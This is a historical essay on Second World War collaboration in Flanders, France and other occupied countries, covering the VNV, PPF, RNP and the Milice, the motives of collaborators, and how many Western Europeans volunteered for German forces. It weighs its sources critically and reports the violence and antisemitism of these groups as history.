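The VNV had traditionally wanted to unite Flanders with the Netherlands. According to CegeSoma, the Belgian state archives' centre for the study of war, it dropped this aim after the invasion and recognised Hitler as supreme leader. This describes the VNV's public position better than its leaders' hopes. According to *Greep naar de macht*, Elias, a lawyer and historian, told SD officers that his task was to form the Dutch and the Flemings into one people. He also said history would show "whether the Führer really is the Führer", and then tried to soften the remark.

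The SS wanted to absorb Flanders into the Reich. Himmler had no senior SS and police leader in Belgium to represent him, as Rauter did in the Netherlands, so in 1940 the SS set up a Flemish political branch, the Algemeene SS Vlaanderen. The branch remained small, but DeVlag, a prewar society for German-Flemish cultural exchange, later became a much larger organization promoting the same policy.

The German military administration did not want to lose control of Belgium to Himmler. Its head of civil affairs, Eggert Reeder, had kept the VNV at a distance because of its Greater Dutch aims, but he moved closer to it as the SS gained influence. Gottlob Berger, who ran recruitment for the Waffen-SS, accused him of supporting the VNV against the SS. The source for this quarrel is Berger's own report, which *Greep naar de macht* treats with great caution. However, other evidence also shows Reeder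 using the party as a counterweight to the SS.

The two Flemish movements therefore had rival German patrons, and each had to prove that it was worth supporting, which it could do by supplying soldiers. In April 1941 De Clercq ordered his followers to recruit for the Waffen-SS, the only German force then allowed to enlist foreigners. In *De Vlaamse Oostfronters*, a study of the volunteers, Carrein thinks Berger may have persuaded De Clercq by falsely promising to put the Flemish SS under the VNV's control.

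In May 1941 the VNV merged with Verdinaso, another authoritarian movement, and the Flemish section of Rex. It still did not get the political monopoly it wanted, because the Flemish SS kept opposing it. By August its leaders had lost much of their confidence in collaboration, partly, according to De Wever, because Germany had promised them nothing about the future of Flanders. But withdrawing would have left collaboration to people who wanted annexation, so the VNV kept making concessions to avoid a worse outcome.

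Germany probably did not plan this rivalry from the start, since much of it grew out of the conflict between Reeder and Himmler, but the SS certainly exploited it. Carrein notes that Himmler backed national legions in the "Germanic" countries only to draw men away from the nationalist parties. In July 1944 Hitler ordered the annexation of Flanders, and the VNV lost its political power.

### The Flemish Legion

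By June 1941, 500 to 800 Flemings were serving in the Waffen-SS. Some had enlisted at De Clercq's request, but others came from labour camps in northern France, where recruiters were active that spring. De Clercq later complained to Himmler that recruiters had tricked about 140 Flemings into joining the SS. His evidence came from soldiers on leave, so Carrein is cautious about the number.

The VNV was much more enthusiastic about the plan for a Flemish Legion, announced on 8 July 1941. The party expected an independent army with Flemish officers and Dutch as the language of command, which nationalists could see as the beginning of a state. The campaign against the Soviet Union also appealed to Catholics who had feared communism since before the war. Recruiters promised farmers land in the East after four years' service.

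The recruits learned at their training camp in occupied Poland that most of these promises were false. German officers commanded the unit, discipline was harsh and instructors routinely humiliated the men. Although the Legion was nominally separate from the Waffen-SS, the SS ran it from the beginning. The VNV could hardly protest without weakening its position against DeVlag.

In November 1941 the Legion joined the siege of Leningrad. Reimond Tollenaere, the VNV's propaganda chief and its most prominent volunteer, was killed there by friendly fire in January 1942. The party held memorial ceremonies and toured Flanders with the slogan "With Europe against Bolshevism", but recruitment stayed low all year. By March 1943 the VNV and DeVlag were on such bad terms that their volunteers left for training in separate contingents.

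On 17 May 1943 the SS dissolved the Legion and put its men into an ordinary Waffen-SS unit, the assault brigade Langemarck. About 200 men, known as the "rebels", refused to take the SS oath, and the SS sent them to other units or penal units. De Wever dates Elias's break with the SS to 14 August. Elias then stopped the VNV's recruiting for the Waffen-SS, but not for the German navy, the Nazi motor corps or the construction service Organisation Todt. The party press reported the decision late and ambiguously.

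Many VNV members kept enlisting after the halt. Carrein examined an SS welfare office's transport lists, which often recorded the volunteers' politics. Between the halt and January 1944, 40 per cent of the 143 men listed from Flanders still gave the VNV or its youth movement as their affiliation. In 1944 the share fell to 26 per cent of 182 men. These samples are small, and SS clerks may have pressed recruits to deny belonging to the VNV.

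Carrein found from the same office's monthly totals that enlistment within Flanders fell after the summer of 1943. Total enlistment rose only because of Flemings who enlisted in Germany, 1,576 of them by July 1944. These figures raise doubts about a common explanation for late enlistment, argued by George Stein and other historians, that foreign recruitment rose as Germany began to lose because compromised collaborators fled to the front.

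Hundreds of thousands of Flemings were in Germany as prisoners of war or workers, and recruiters visited the labour camps constantly. One forced labourer recalled that officials had summoned his group to an address in Berlin and asked them to sign a paper without explaining that it was for the Eastern Front. Jef François, a Flemish SS leader, told investigators in 1945 that recruiters had threatened or deceived many of the camp recruits. He may have said this to protect them, so it is hard to say how many of the 1,576 were really volunteers.

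About 6,400 Flemings had enlisted by September 1944, and roughly 1,000 of them died. Historians assume that another 4,000, many of them refugees, joined in Germany after the Allies reached Belgium, which gives the usual total of about 10,000. Only about half of these men enlisted in Flanders, so the total greatly overstates how many people the VNV and DeVlag persuaded to leave home and fight.

Carrein's lists cover 3,262 men who enlisted in Flanders from November 1941 onwards. Their average age was 22.7, and almost a third said they belonged to no party. Most of the few whose occupations were recorded were workers. The head of the welfare office wrote in February 1942 that most had joined for food and money, but he was asking Berlin for funds at the time. The Waffen-SS paid less than safer German services open to Flemings, so pay is a poor explanation for choosing the SS, although some men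 may not have compared the options. The lists leave out about 1,500 earlier volunteers, probably including the most committed VNV members.

### Nationalists or Nazis?

After the war, many former collaborators said they had used Germany to achieve Flemish self-rule, or had fought only to defend their faith. Resentment of the post-war trials helped these accounts survive. Sax points out in *'t Was voor ons ideaal* that the Dutch call their trials a "purge", while Belgians speak of "repression".

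De Wever's 1984 study of the Eastern Front volunteers and his 1994 history of the VNV did much to discredit the excuse. He finds that De Clercq fully accepted National Socialism and intended from the start of the occupation to turn the VNV into a National Socialist unity party. A draft programme from the summer of 1940 is titled "Programme of the National Socialist Movement for Flanders". Elias opposed annexation, but under him the party remained, in De Wever's words, virulently antisemitic. Its weekly was still attacking Jews on 2 September 1944, the day before British troops reached Brussels.

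Aline Sax studied individual collaborators because a party's programme does not show what its members believed. For her doctoral thesis, she sampled 326 court files of people convicted of collaboration (*Voor Vlaanderen, Volk en Führer*, 2012). She avoided interviews because decades of apologetic memoirs had influenced what former collaborators and their children remembered. The files also contained statements by neighbours, colleagues and local policemen. Of the people in her sample, 88 per cent were men, and most came from the lower social classes.

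Sax identified about sixteen kinds of motive and divided the collaborators into three groups:

| Motives found in the file | Share |
|---|---|
| Ideological only | 40% |
| Ideological and personal | 28% |
| Personal only | 32% |

People in the mixed group believed in the "New Order", the Nazi-led Europe that Germany promised, but acted on this belief only when doing so also solved a personal problem such as unemployment. Most of those with purely personal motives collaborated mainly for money.

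She then analysed the believers' letters and other personal writings. They combined German Nazi ideas with Flemish ones and saw no conflict. Many felt a personal bond with Hitler, often until the end of the war. Sax concludes that Nazism was a goal in itself for them and not a means to a hidden Flemish aim. They gave Nazism a local form, in which Flanders and its people replaced the "blood and soil" of German propaganda.

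Her evidence on convicted collaborators is good, but they were probably more active than the average VNV member. Her estimate that 68 per cent had ideological motives could also be too low, since defendants had reason to deny being Nazis. Her findings about world view apply mainly to believers who left writings behind.

The timing of those writings is another problem. In *Genadeloos breken, rusteloos bouwen* (CegeSoma, 2025), De Baedts argues that earlier studies treated joining as the end of a person's political development. He compares letters that four Flemish soldiers wrote at different times and finds that they became more radical during the war. A letter full of Nazi language from 1943 may therefore be poor evidence of why its author enlisted in 1941.

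The four men are not typical, since they were students or fairly prosperous, and sympathetic editors published their letters. But their careers show how easily a nationalist could join the SS. Marcel Vercoutter and his wife belonged to the VNV before the war. He left the party for the Flemish SS, volunteered for the Wiking division in late 1940 and later served in Das Reich, a mainly German division.

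Research on the volunteers' conduct has also undermined their image as innocent idealists. CegeSoma's *The use of Violence in Times of War* describes a 2019 book by the historian Frank Seberechts as the first thorough study of war crimes that Flemish volunteers committed or witnessed on the Eastern Front.

The evidence shows a clear difference between the two camps over the future of Flanders, but a much less clear one over Nazism, which both accepted. Nationalism explains why the VNV had a large following before the Germans arrived, though most of its voters did not follow it into collaboration. The closest thing to a test of the volunteers' priorities came in 1943, when the Legion was dissolved and men who had enlisted only for Flanders had good reason to refuse the SS oath. About 200 refused, and the new brigade still had around 2,000 men that December. But men who refused could be sent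 to a penal unit, so some who took the oath may have wanted to refuse.

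## Why did the French collaborationist parties stay small and divided?

The two main French collaborationist parties probably had no more than about 50,000 members between them, in a country of 40 million people. Relative to population, the Danish Nazi party had about four times as many and Nasjonal Samling more than ten times as many. Flemish nationalists could hope that a German victory would give them a state of their own, whereas the French already had a state, which Germany had just defeated. The French parties also spent much of the occupation competing with each other for members and German favour.

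### Doriot and the PPF

Jacques Doriot had been a leading Communist and the mayor of Saint-Denis, a working-class suburb of Paris. The Communist Party expelled him in 1934 and then adopted much the same policy he had argued for, an alliance with the Socialists. This alliance, the Popular Front, won the 1936 general election. Doriot founded the French Popular Party (PPF) that June. *Le Parti Populaire Français dans le Finistère (1936-1945)* (Bars, 2022), a master's thesis on the party in western Brittany, describes his hatred of communism by then as visceral. But he kept some Communist habits, such as calling the party's leadership the Politburo.

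The PPF's early membership was mixed. In his entry on the party in the *Historical Dictionary of World War II France*, edited by Gordon (1998), the historian Paul Jankowski describes a large group of working-class former Communists alongside right-wing employers and disenchanted writers. *Parti Populaire Française*, by the archive portal EHRI, adds the lower middle class and some young intellectuals. French financiers and Mussolini's government helped to fund the party.

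The share of former Communists among the members of Doriot's party is uncertain, but it probably fell before the war. Recruits came from older far-right movements, including the royalist Action Française. In 1937 Doriot lost Saint-Denis, where he had the most working-class support, to the Communists.

The change was smaller at the top of the party. Former Communists such as Henri Barbé and Paul Marion had helped to found it, and others, including Marcel Gitton, a former secretary of the Communist Party, joined after Hitler and Stalin signed their pact in August 1939. So many of Doriot's closest colleagues in 1940 were ex-Communists that the Vichy government distrusted them.

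The PPF was strongest in the Paris region and around Lyon, Bordeaux and Marseille, and it also put effort into Algeria. Finistère, the department Bars studied, was mostly rural and strongly Catholic, and conservative parties already dominated much of it. The PPF gained only a small foothold there and grew a little between 1941 and 1943. Some of its local groups seem to have formed around people who shared the party's ideas, without much direction from Paris.

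Before the war Doriot said his party had better things to do than fight Jews, and a Jewish member sat on its Politburo until he died in 1938. By 1941 Doriot was writing that a Jew was not a man but a "stinking beast". Jankowski thinks the membership also changed, becoming increasingly marginal, idle or criminal under the occupation. This fits the party's earlier loss of respectable supporters such as the industrialist Pierre Pucheu, who resigned over Doriot's support for the Munich agreement. But Jankowski gives no figures, and may overstate the change because street fighters are easier to notice than members who only paid their dues.

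### Déat and the RNP

Marcel Déat came from the moderate left. He broke with the Socialist Party in 1933, was briefly air minister in 1936 and wrote a famous article in 1939 against going to war for Danzig. He founded the National Popular Rally (RNP) in February 1941, less than two months after Pétain had dismissed Laval. It backed Laval against the "reactionaries" around Pétain and had the support of both Laval and the German ambassador, Otto Abetz.

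The RNP began as a coalition. Déat shared the leadership with Eugène Deloncle, whose Revolutionary Social Movement (MSR) came from the far right. Before the war Deloncle had led the Cagoule, a secret organisation that plotted against the Republic. The other leaders included Jean Goy, the president of a right-wing veterans' association, and Jean Fontenoy, a journalist who had already been a Communist and a member of the PPF.

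The coalition lasted about seven months. On 27 August 1941 a gunman wounded Laval and Déat at a rally for the newly formed LVF. Déat blamed Deloncle and, while recovering, had his supporters throw the MSR out of the party's headquarters. The French and German police let them do it.

After the split, the RNP looked for recruits on the non-communist left. Déat brought in former socialists, trade unionists and teachers, and one of them, Georges Albertini, reorganised the party and gave it a more republican image than its rivals. It also attracted relatively more women than the other parties did, and some of these women probably hoped that joining would bring a husband or son home from a German prison camp. So the party may have included people with little interest in Déat's programme, even though it had few jobs to offer.

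### Claimed and actual membership

French party leaders exaggerated their membership even more than Flemish ones.

| Party | Members claimed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PPF, before the war | About 100,000 | Perhaps 100,000 at its peak |
| PPF, under the occupation | | 22,000 |
| RNP | 500,000 | Never more than 30,000 |
| French National Collectivist Party (PFNC) | 32,000 | 800 |

The PPF's pre-war membership is uncertain. Jankowski thinks it may have reached 100,000 in 1936, when the Popular Front's victory and a wave of strikes alarmed much of the right, and that it fell by more than half within two years. Bars dates the same total to 1938. Jankowski's date seems more likely, since the alarm had passed by 1938 and Doriot had lost his town hall. Both historians describe a party in decline before the defeat of 1940, so the PPF had fewer than 100,000 members when the occupation began.

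The wartime figure of 22,000 PPF members is weaker evidence and best treated as a rough guide, because it comes second-hand from *French National Collectivist Party*, an online article about one of the PPF's smallest competitors. The *Historical Dictionary* gives a maximum of 30,000 for the RNP. The two figures add up to about 50,000, which could be too high if the RNP was well below its maximum when the PPF had 22,000 members. The number of people who belonged to either party at some point must have been higher, since many moved between them or left.

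The leaders had good reasons to exaggerate their membership. Each hoped to run the single party of a fascist France, and to claim that role he needed to appear to have a mass following. Pierre Clémenti, who led the PFNC, refused to merge with anyone because he expected his own movement to become that party, a claim that would have been hard to sustain if he had admitted to having only 800 members. German money for newspapers and offices gave the parties another reason to look large, as well as the means to do so. By 1941 the Paris daily *L'Œuvre* was backing Déat, and another, *Le Petit Parisien*, was backing Doriot.

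### Why they never united

The first attempt to form a single party came in July 1940, weeks after the armistice, when the politician Gaston Bergery proposed a mass movement to link Pétain with the French people. A German ban on French parties had restricted Doriot's PPF, so he took up the idea and launched the Rally for the National Revolution, which he intended to lead. Vichy was suspicious of the ex-Communists around him. The Germans thought he was too unpredictable and preferred more conventional politicians, such as Laval and Déat. Pétain mentioned the movement in a message that October, but it came to nothing.

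Vichy also obstructed the PPF directly. Pucheu, who had left the party in 1939, became Pétain's interior minister in July 1941. He harassed his former colleagues and made it hard for them to recruit in the unoccupied zone. Pucheu was himself a hardliner who put the French police at Germany's disposal and helped create special courts that sentenced Communists to death. His dispute with Doriot was over who would hold power. Vichy nevertheless gave the PPF money, perhaps to gain some influence over Doriot or to counterbalance Déat, who was working for Laval's return.

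Personal rivalry and old political loyalties also kept the parties apart. The RNP's leaders considered the PPF too Stalinist in its methods and staff, a complaint socialists had long made about Communists. Competition was worst where two parties wanted the same recruits. Clémenti, who wanted to recruit the same workers as Doriot, said Doriot had sold out to Jews and capitalists. After the autumn of 1941, Déat's teachers and trade unionists were mostly a different group from Doriot's former Communists and right-wing militants. This gave the two parties less to fight over, but it also made a merger less attractive to both.

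German policy made the division harder to overcome. Abetz wanted to keep the French divided, and one strong party might have made demands of its own. The Germans did not officially authorise the PPF in the occupied zone until late 1941, months after the RNP. When Laval returned to power in April 1942, he asked the Germans to let him absorb the PPF into his own following, but they refused. Déat later tried to gather the collaborationists into a "National Revolutionary Front", but the PPF would not join.

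German policy only partly explains why the parties stayed divided. Abetz had backed the RNP when it was a broad coalition, and that coalition broke up over an assassination attempt and a quarrel between its leaders. The Germans did not create the hostility between Doriot and Déat, but only they could have forced the two into one party, and they chose not to. The two leaders could cooperate when neither had to serve under the other, as in March 1942, when their parties helped set up a relief committee for workers whose homes Allied bombers had hit.

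### Why so few people joined

A merger would not have made the collaborationists a mass movement, because the PPF and RNP together had fewer members than the Dutch NSB, even though France had more than four times the population of the Netherlands. The parties' quarrels may have discouraged some people from joining, but most potential supporters had alternatives to these parties.

The largest of these was the French Social Party (PSF) of François de La Rocque, which succeeded a veterans' league that the government had dissolved in 1936. The PSF may have approached a million members at its peak. In 1938 the police counted 172,120 members in the Paris region, more than the PPF ever had in the whole country. They came mainly from the middle and lower middle classes. La Rocque shared Doriot's anticommunism but refused his offer of an alliance in 1937. He also rejected the label of fascism, though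 historians still debate whether it fits.

After the defeat, La Rocque supported Vichy but kept his distance from it. Some of his followers joined the Resistance, and the Germans eventually deported him. The PSF's choice did not determine what each member did, but it prevented Doriot from taking over the largest existing following on the French right.

Pétain's government also competed with the collaborationist parties for support. It had already abolished parliamentary government, passed antisemitic laws and promised to restore order, so French people who wanted these things did not need to join a party in Paris. In August 1940 Vichy merged the veterans' associations into the French Legion of Veterans, which gave Pétain's admirers a large patriotic movement to join. Norwegians who wanted authoritarian government had no such alternative, because Nasjonal Samling was the only legal party.

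The political scientist René Rémond argued that France was resistant to fascism. Zeev Sternhell, a historian of fascist ideas, and others have replied that French historians underestimated its influence. The low membership of the PPF and RNP does not settle this dispute, because fascist ideas could also spread through Vichy, newspapers or the PSF. Pierre Milza, as summarised by Bars, argues more narrowly that French fascism remained a revolt against the bourgeoisie because it lacked the ruling-class support that had brought Mussolini and Hitler to power. Some businessmen funded the PPF before the war, but after 1940 employers and officials could work with Vichy or deal directly with the Germans, and had little need of Doriot.

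Finally, joining these parties brought few of the rewards that had helped Nasjonal Samling grow. Vichy appointed its own officials, and Déat did not become a minister until March 1944. By then Germany was losing, and his party declined further because he focused on the ministry.

### The Milice

The most dangerous French collaborationist force came from the Legion, Vichy's own veterans' movement. Joseph Darnand, a decorated veteran of both world wars, wanted something more militant, and in 1941 he formed an activist branch, the Service d'ordre légionnaire. On 30 January 1943 Laval turned this branch into the Milice and became its nominal head.

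*The Vichy Milice* (2008), an extract from Vinen's history of life under the occupation, gives the average age of Milice members as 30, compared with 50 in the Legion, the organisation the Milice came from. The Milice explicitly barred Jews. It also recruited more in the cities, partly because the countryside was becoming dangerous for anyone the Resistance might want to kill.

Vinen puts the Milice at about 35,000 members by the liberation. Azéma's archival study *La Milice* (1990) gives a maximum of 30,000, often men of modest background. On either figure, it was at least as large as the RNP at its height and probably larger than the wartime PPF. But most members gave it only a few hours a week. About a quarter belonged to its military wing, the *francs-gardes*, and only some of these were paid professionals. The Milice therefore had about 8,000 armed men and could not send all of them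 into action at once.

The total may also include men who never chose to join. Audiat, in *Waffen SS et Milice*, an account of occupied Paris, claims that in 1944 the Milice automatically enrolled every political party member old enough to bear arms. If he is right, adding Milice membership to party membership would count many people twice. It is unclear how many of these men ever reported for duty.

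Some of the best-known volunteers, such as Henry Charbonneau and Christian de La Mazière, were upper-class young men who wanted adventure and a chance to fight communism. Vinen finds that later recruits were increasingly young, urban and poor, with more obviously material motives. A *franc-garde* could earn 2,500 francs a month when a factory worker earned 1,300. Members might also get better rations or a chance to loot, and recruiters promised some petty criminals shorter sentences. Others joined because Allied bombs had killed their relatives or resisters had threatened them.

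Pay can explain only part of the Milice's recruitment, because most members were unpaid part-timers. More of them could benefit from exemption from compulsory labour in Germany, which Vichy introduced in February 1943, less than three weeks after it founded the Milice. Joining gave a young man a legal way to stay in France, but he could also go into hiding, and membership was dangerous. Resisters shot a member dead in Marseille that April, and by late November the underground newspaper *Combat* had reported 25 dead and 27 wounded. Men who joined after that knew they might be killed, so avoiding work in Germany is unlikely to have been reason enough for most of them.

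At first the Milice was poorly armed. Darnand was still an anti-German nationalist of a kind, and Vinen writes that he seems to have talked of supporting de Gaulle's Free French just before he took an SS commission in August 1943. The Germans began to supply the Milice with weapons that November.

### The Milice in 1944

The Milice became more useful as the ordinary police became less active. Earlier in the occupation the French police had eagerly hunted Communists and carried out orders to deport Jews. According to the German historian Bernd Kasten, writing in Gordon's dictionary, their activity fell sharply in 1943. Most had little interest in catching men who had avoided labour service or in fighting the maquis, the resistance bands that many of these men had joined. Darnand, who wanted to pursue both, took charge of the whole police in January 1944.

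The Germans then allowed the Milice to move into the northern zone. Audiat describes Parisians' surprise in February when what seemed to be a new kind of occupier arrived, in khaki shirts. Many had not known the Milice existed.

Resisters often feared miliciens more than the Gestapo. Miliciens spoke the local dialect and knew the area and its people, so they could find informers and notice strangers more easily than Germans could. They rounded up resisters and Jews for deportation and tortured prisoners for information. They were much less effective in open combat. In March 1944 they failed to destroy a maquis on the Glières plateau in the Alps, and German troops had to finish the operation.

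The Milice also murdered prominent opponents, including Victor Basch, an elderly philosopher who had led the League of Human Rights. On 28 June 1944 resisters disguised as miliciens killed Vichy's propaganda minister, Philippe Henriot, in his apartment. In reprisal the Milice murdered Georges Mandel, a Jewish former interior minister, and one of its officers, Paul Touvier, had seven Jews shot at Rillieux-la-Pape, near Lyon. In 1994 Touvier became the first Frenchman convicted of crimes against humanity. On 14 July 1944 *francs-gardes* put down a revolt at the Santé prison in Paris and killed 34 prisoners.

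Pétain waited until August 1944, when the Allies were advancing across France, to condemn the Milice's excesses in a letter to Darnand. Darnand replied that Pétain might have objected sooner. Azéma describes the Milice as perfectly at home in the structures of the French state.

PPF members did similar work outside the Milice. The German police thought the Milice was too French, so they set up other groups as a counterweight, with recruits from the PPF. One of these groups hunted young men hiding to avoid labour service. In Lyon, PPF members formed their own group to fight the Resistance with "terror against terror". These groups often acted without the party's control, so the collaborationists had no single command even when the Germans sponsored their violence.

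The liberation did not unite them either. At Le Grand-Bornand, in the Alps, resisters executed 76 captured miliciens on 24 August 1944. Those who escaped went to Germany, where the remains of the Vichy government settled at Sigmaringen. Doriot set up a rival headquarters at Mainau, on Lake Constance, with his own newspaper and radio station, and tried to become the exiles' leader. Allied aircraft killed him on 22 February 1945 while he was driving to Sigmaringen, and his party collapsed.

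## How many Western Europeans enlisted, and why did French recruitment fall short?

Between 65,000 and 70,000 people from the five occupied countries enlisted in the German army or the Waffen-SS, roughly one in every thousand inhabitants. France had more than three-fifths of the five countries' combined population but supplied fewer than a fifth of the volunteers. France's rival parties cooperated long enough to found the LVF in July 1941, but fewer than 6,000 men passed its selection in three years.

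### Enlistment by country

Bundgård Christensen and colleagues estimate that 45,000 to 50,000 Germanic volunteers entered the Waffen-SS. The table's first four rows break down that total, which also includes a few Britons, Swiss and Swedes. The rates use rounded wartime populations.

| Origin | Volunteers | Population | Volunteers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 23,000–25,000 | 9.0 million | 2.6–2.8 |
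| Flanders | About 10,000 | 4.2 million | 2.4 |
| Norway | About 6,000 | 3.0 million | 2.0 |
| Denmark | About 6,000 | 3.9 million | 1.5 |
| French-speaking Belgium, with Brussels | 7,000–8,000 | 4.1 million | 1.7–2.0 |
| France | About 12,600 | 40 million | 0.3 |

The last two rows include men who served in the German army. For France, Barbier's (2023) master's thesis on the French dead, *Les volontaires français décédés sous l'uniforme allemand*, gives a figure of 8,000 men in the Waffen-SS. Adding the LVF's 5,800 men and subtracting the roughly 1,200 who moved from it to the SS gives a total of about 12,600.

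About four times as many Dutch as Danes enlisted, but the Dutch enlistment rate was less than twice the Danish rate and only about 10% higher than the Flemish rate.

These rates are too rough for a close ranking. The Flemish rate falls to the Danish level if we exclude the 4,000 or so men who probably joined in Germany after September 1944. The Danish rate also depends on how strictly the SS screened applicants. About 12,000 Danes applied, or three per 1,000 people, and without a similar count of Dutch applicants it is hard to say that Danes were less willing to serve than the Dutch.

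None of this comes close to explaining the gap with France. Barbier also cites a total of 30,000 Frenchmen who fought for Germany, including some members of the Milice. Even that would be 0.75 per 1,000 inhabitants, half the Danish rate.

### Norwegians and Danes

The Norwegian total may be too high for the Waffen-SS alone. The Czech Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment in Norway* gives about 6,000 for all the German armed forces, including 400 to 500 in the navy and 75 in the air force. It puts the number who volunteered for Waffen-SS units on the Eastern Front at about 4,500. Some of the others probably served in SS guard units in Norway. If 4,500 is the better figure, Norway's rate was the same as Denmark's.

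The SS began recruiting Norwegians for its Nordland regiment in January 1941, and about 500 joined that year. The Norwegian Legion, founded after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, had attracted about 2,300 men by early 1943. Recruiters promised that it would fight in Finland, which had won the sympathy of many Norwegians when the Soviet Union attacked it in 1939. The first 700 men went to the Leningrad front instead, in February 1942. Quisling hoped the Legion would grow into an army of his own, but it never had more than one battalion at a time. The SS withdrew it from the front and disbanded it in early 1943.

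Some Norwegians did eventually reach Finland. A volunteer ski company arrived in April 1943, and an SS ski battalion of more than 600 men followed in January 1944. The battalion retreated into northern Norway with the German army that autumn. The Germans reinforced it with reserve policemen and used it against the Norwegian resistance.

The Danish legion, Frikorps Danmark, fought at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, in 1942. Its commander, Christian Frederik von Schalburg, died there within weeks of the legion's arrival. Men from both legions later served under German command in the Nordland division, alongside recruits from other countries.

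About 3,600 Norwegians saw combat and 852 died in action. That is nearly a quarter of those who fought and about one in seven of those who enlisted, compared with one in three Danes who enlisted. Norwegian volunteers may have been less likely to reach the front, or may have served on quieter parts of it.

The totals also leave out women. About 1,000 Norwegian women served with the German Red Cross on the Eastern Front, and Norwegian courts later convicted them of treason but gave them fairly light sentences.

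### Why Estes counts 100,000

Estes's *A European Anabasis* covers 100,000 Western European volunteers, about twice the number of Germanic volunteers in the Waffen-SS. The total is higher because it includes Spain and counts volunteers in the German army as well as the SS. Spain was never occupied, and Franco's government raised the Blue Division to fight under German command in Russia. According to Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Hitler's Spanish Legion*, 47,000 people served in the division between August 1941 and March 1944.

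Adding the Spaniards to the Germanic volunteers gives 92,000 to 97,000, so Spain accounts for almost the whole difference. Adding the Walloons and the French would bring the total to at least 110,000, so Estes's figure is either rounded or based on lower estimates for some countries. The order of the contingents is clearer. *Essential study of foreign volunteers*, Gyllenhaal's (2020) review of the book, ranks them by size: Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Denmark and Norway.

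Estes leaves out the navy and air force because far more foreigners served on land. For France, including them and the construction service Organisation Todt would add more than 9,000 men to the roughly 12,600 in the army and the SS. Barbier reports about 2,000 Frenchmen in transport units and other posts linked to the German air force, probably more than 2,000 in the navy and over 5,000 in Organisation Todt. Many of these men drove lorries or built fortifications, so they do not belong in a count of men who volunteered to fight.

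### What the LVF's numbers mean

The LVF's recruits reported to a barracks at Versailles, where the first arrived on 25 August 1941. Each man received a registration number before his medical examination. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The files of the LVF and the Légion tricolore*, Éric Lefèvre's guide to the surviving records, the barracks had issued about 13,400 numbers by August 1944. Fewer than 6,000 men were fit to serve.

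Lemmes treats the 13,400 as separate applicants, but many men came back two or three times and received a new number each time. If, for example, a fifth of the numbers went to men who had already been examined, only about 10,700 people applied and more than half of them got in. The true proportion is unknown because the records are incomplete, and the card file of men who passed the medical examination is missing all names beginning with L to Z.

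Lefèvre's figures need some checking, because Barbier criticises the books Lefèvre wrote with Jean Mabire for their unclear sourcing and open sympathy with the volunteers. But the figures agree with an October 1944 report that Bene found in the French national archives (*Les derniers jours de la Légion des volontaires français contre le bolchevisme*, 2013), which lists 13,400 volunteers, of whom 5,800 were accepted. Barbier's own figure of 10,000 for the LVF is much harder to accept, and may include men the doctors turned away.

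Doriot and his allies had hoped for 30,000 men, but Hitler set a limit of 15,000 according to Bene and Barbier, or 10,000 according to some other accounts. The LVF enrolled about a fifth of the men its founders wanted and, if the limit was 15,000, less than two-fifths of the number Hitler allowed.

### Why so few Frenchmen enlisted

Strict selection accounts for part of the shortfall. German army doctors rejected almost half of the first recruits. According to *Soldiers of the Légion des Volontaires Français*, a post on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, the LVF refused 4,600 applicants on medical grounds and 3,000 on "moral" ones, which presumably meant a police record. A blog is weak evidence, but these figures account exactly for the difference between the 13,400 who applied and the 5,800 who were accepted.

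Even so, accepting every applicant would have given the LVF fewer than half the men Doriot wanted. It opened 137 recruiting offices across France, some in homes seized from Jews, but struggled to enlist more than 3,000 men in its first months, or about 20 per office.

Vichy gave the LVF little help. Pétain's government allowed Frenchmen to enlist, but it refused material aid and forbade officers on armistice leave to join. Hitler also insisted that the LVF remain a private venture and recruit only in the occupied zone, because an official French contingent might have made France look like Germany's ally rather than a defeated country. Recruiters found ways to work in the unoccupied south anyway. Pétain did write to the LVF's colonel that his men held part of France's military honour, but Vichy gave the LVF much less support than Franco gave the Blue Division.

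The Germans also kept recruiters away from French prisoners of war, so the LVF could not draw on well over a million trained soldiers. It probably lost few recruits as a result, since Degrelle was allowed to appeal to Belgian prisoners and only about 140 joined him.

Many Frenchmen still saw the German army as the enemy it had been in 1940, and having to wear its uniform put off nationalists. The LVF had promised its men French uniforms, but at their training camp in occupied Poland they received German ones with a small tricolour badge on the sleeve. The Germans sent about 60 men home, some for refusing to wear the uniform, and imprisoned a few others who would not swear allegiance to Hitler.

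The quarrels between the parties continued inside the regiment. Doriot enlisted in the first contingent, and his followers clashed with Deloncle's, especially among the officers. Déat publicly named a French general as commander without asking him, and the general refused. The post went to Roger Labonne, a 60-year-old colonial officer who had won several citations in the First World War. Many of his subordinates were less qualified. One lieutenant later wrote that men could easily pass themselves off as officers by altering their military papers. A French major judged that at most 40 per cent of the men could use their weapons effectively.

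About 2,400 men left for the front near Moscow at the end of October 1941. The regiment attacked Soviet positions unsuccessfully and spent a few weeks in extreme cold. Bene puts its dead and wounded at about 1,000. The Germans then removed Russian émigrés, non-white volunteers, men of German origin and officers who were too old. About half the men remained after this reorganisation, and the Germans told them to stay out of politics. From 1942 the LVF fought partisans behind the front in Russia and Belorussia, where it burned villages and killed civilians.

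The defeat near Moscow made it harder to recruit replacements, but it came too late to explain the low numbers of the first summer. The German uniform alone cannot explain why France fell so far behind its neighbours either. The Walloon and Flemish legions had similar disappointments and losses, yet Belgians enlisted at more than five times the French rate.

A better explanation is that France had fewer committed collaborationists. The PPF and RNP had about 50,000 members between them, so France supplied roughly one volunteer for every four party members. The ratio was about the same in Denmark, one for every three in the Netherlands and one for every seven in Norway. The comparison is rough because many volunteers belonged to no party, but France's enlistment was quite ordinary relative to the size of its parties. Much of what kept people out of those parties, including the appeal of Vichy,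 probably also kept them out of the LVF.

### The Tricolour Legion

In the summer of 1942 Vichy tried to take over the LVF. Jacques Benoist-Méchin, a secretary of state in Laval's government, thought the Germans were wasting it and wanted a French equivalent of the Blue Division. The new Tricolour Legion was to fight on the Eastern Front and also in the French colonies, against British and Free French troops. Laval supported the plan, partly to weaken the parties in Paris.

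The plan removed some of the obstacles that had hurt the LVF. A law of 18 July guaranteed the volunteers' benefits, and soldiers in Vichy's army could now take leave to join. The legion had its own barracks at Guéret, in central France. But the German army ignored the change and kept treating the LVF as one of its regiments. On 17 September Hitler banned the Tricolour Legion on the grounds that it breached the armistice.

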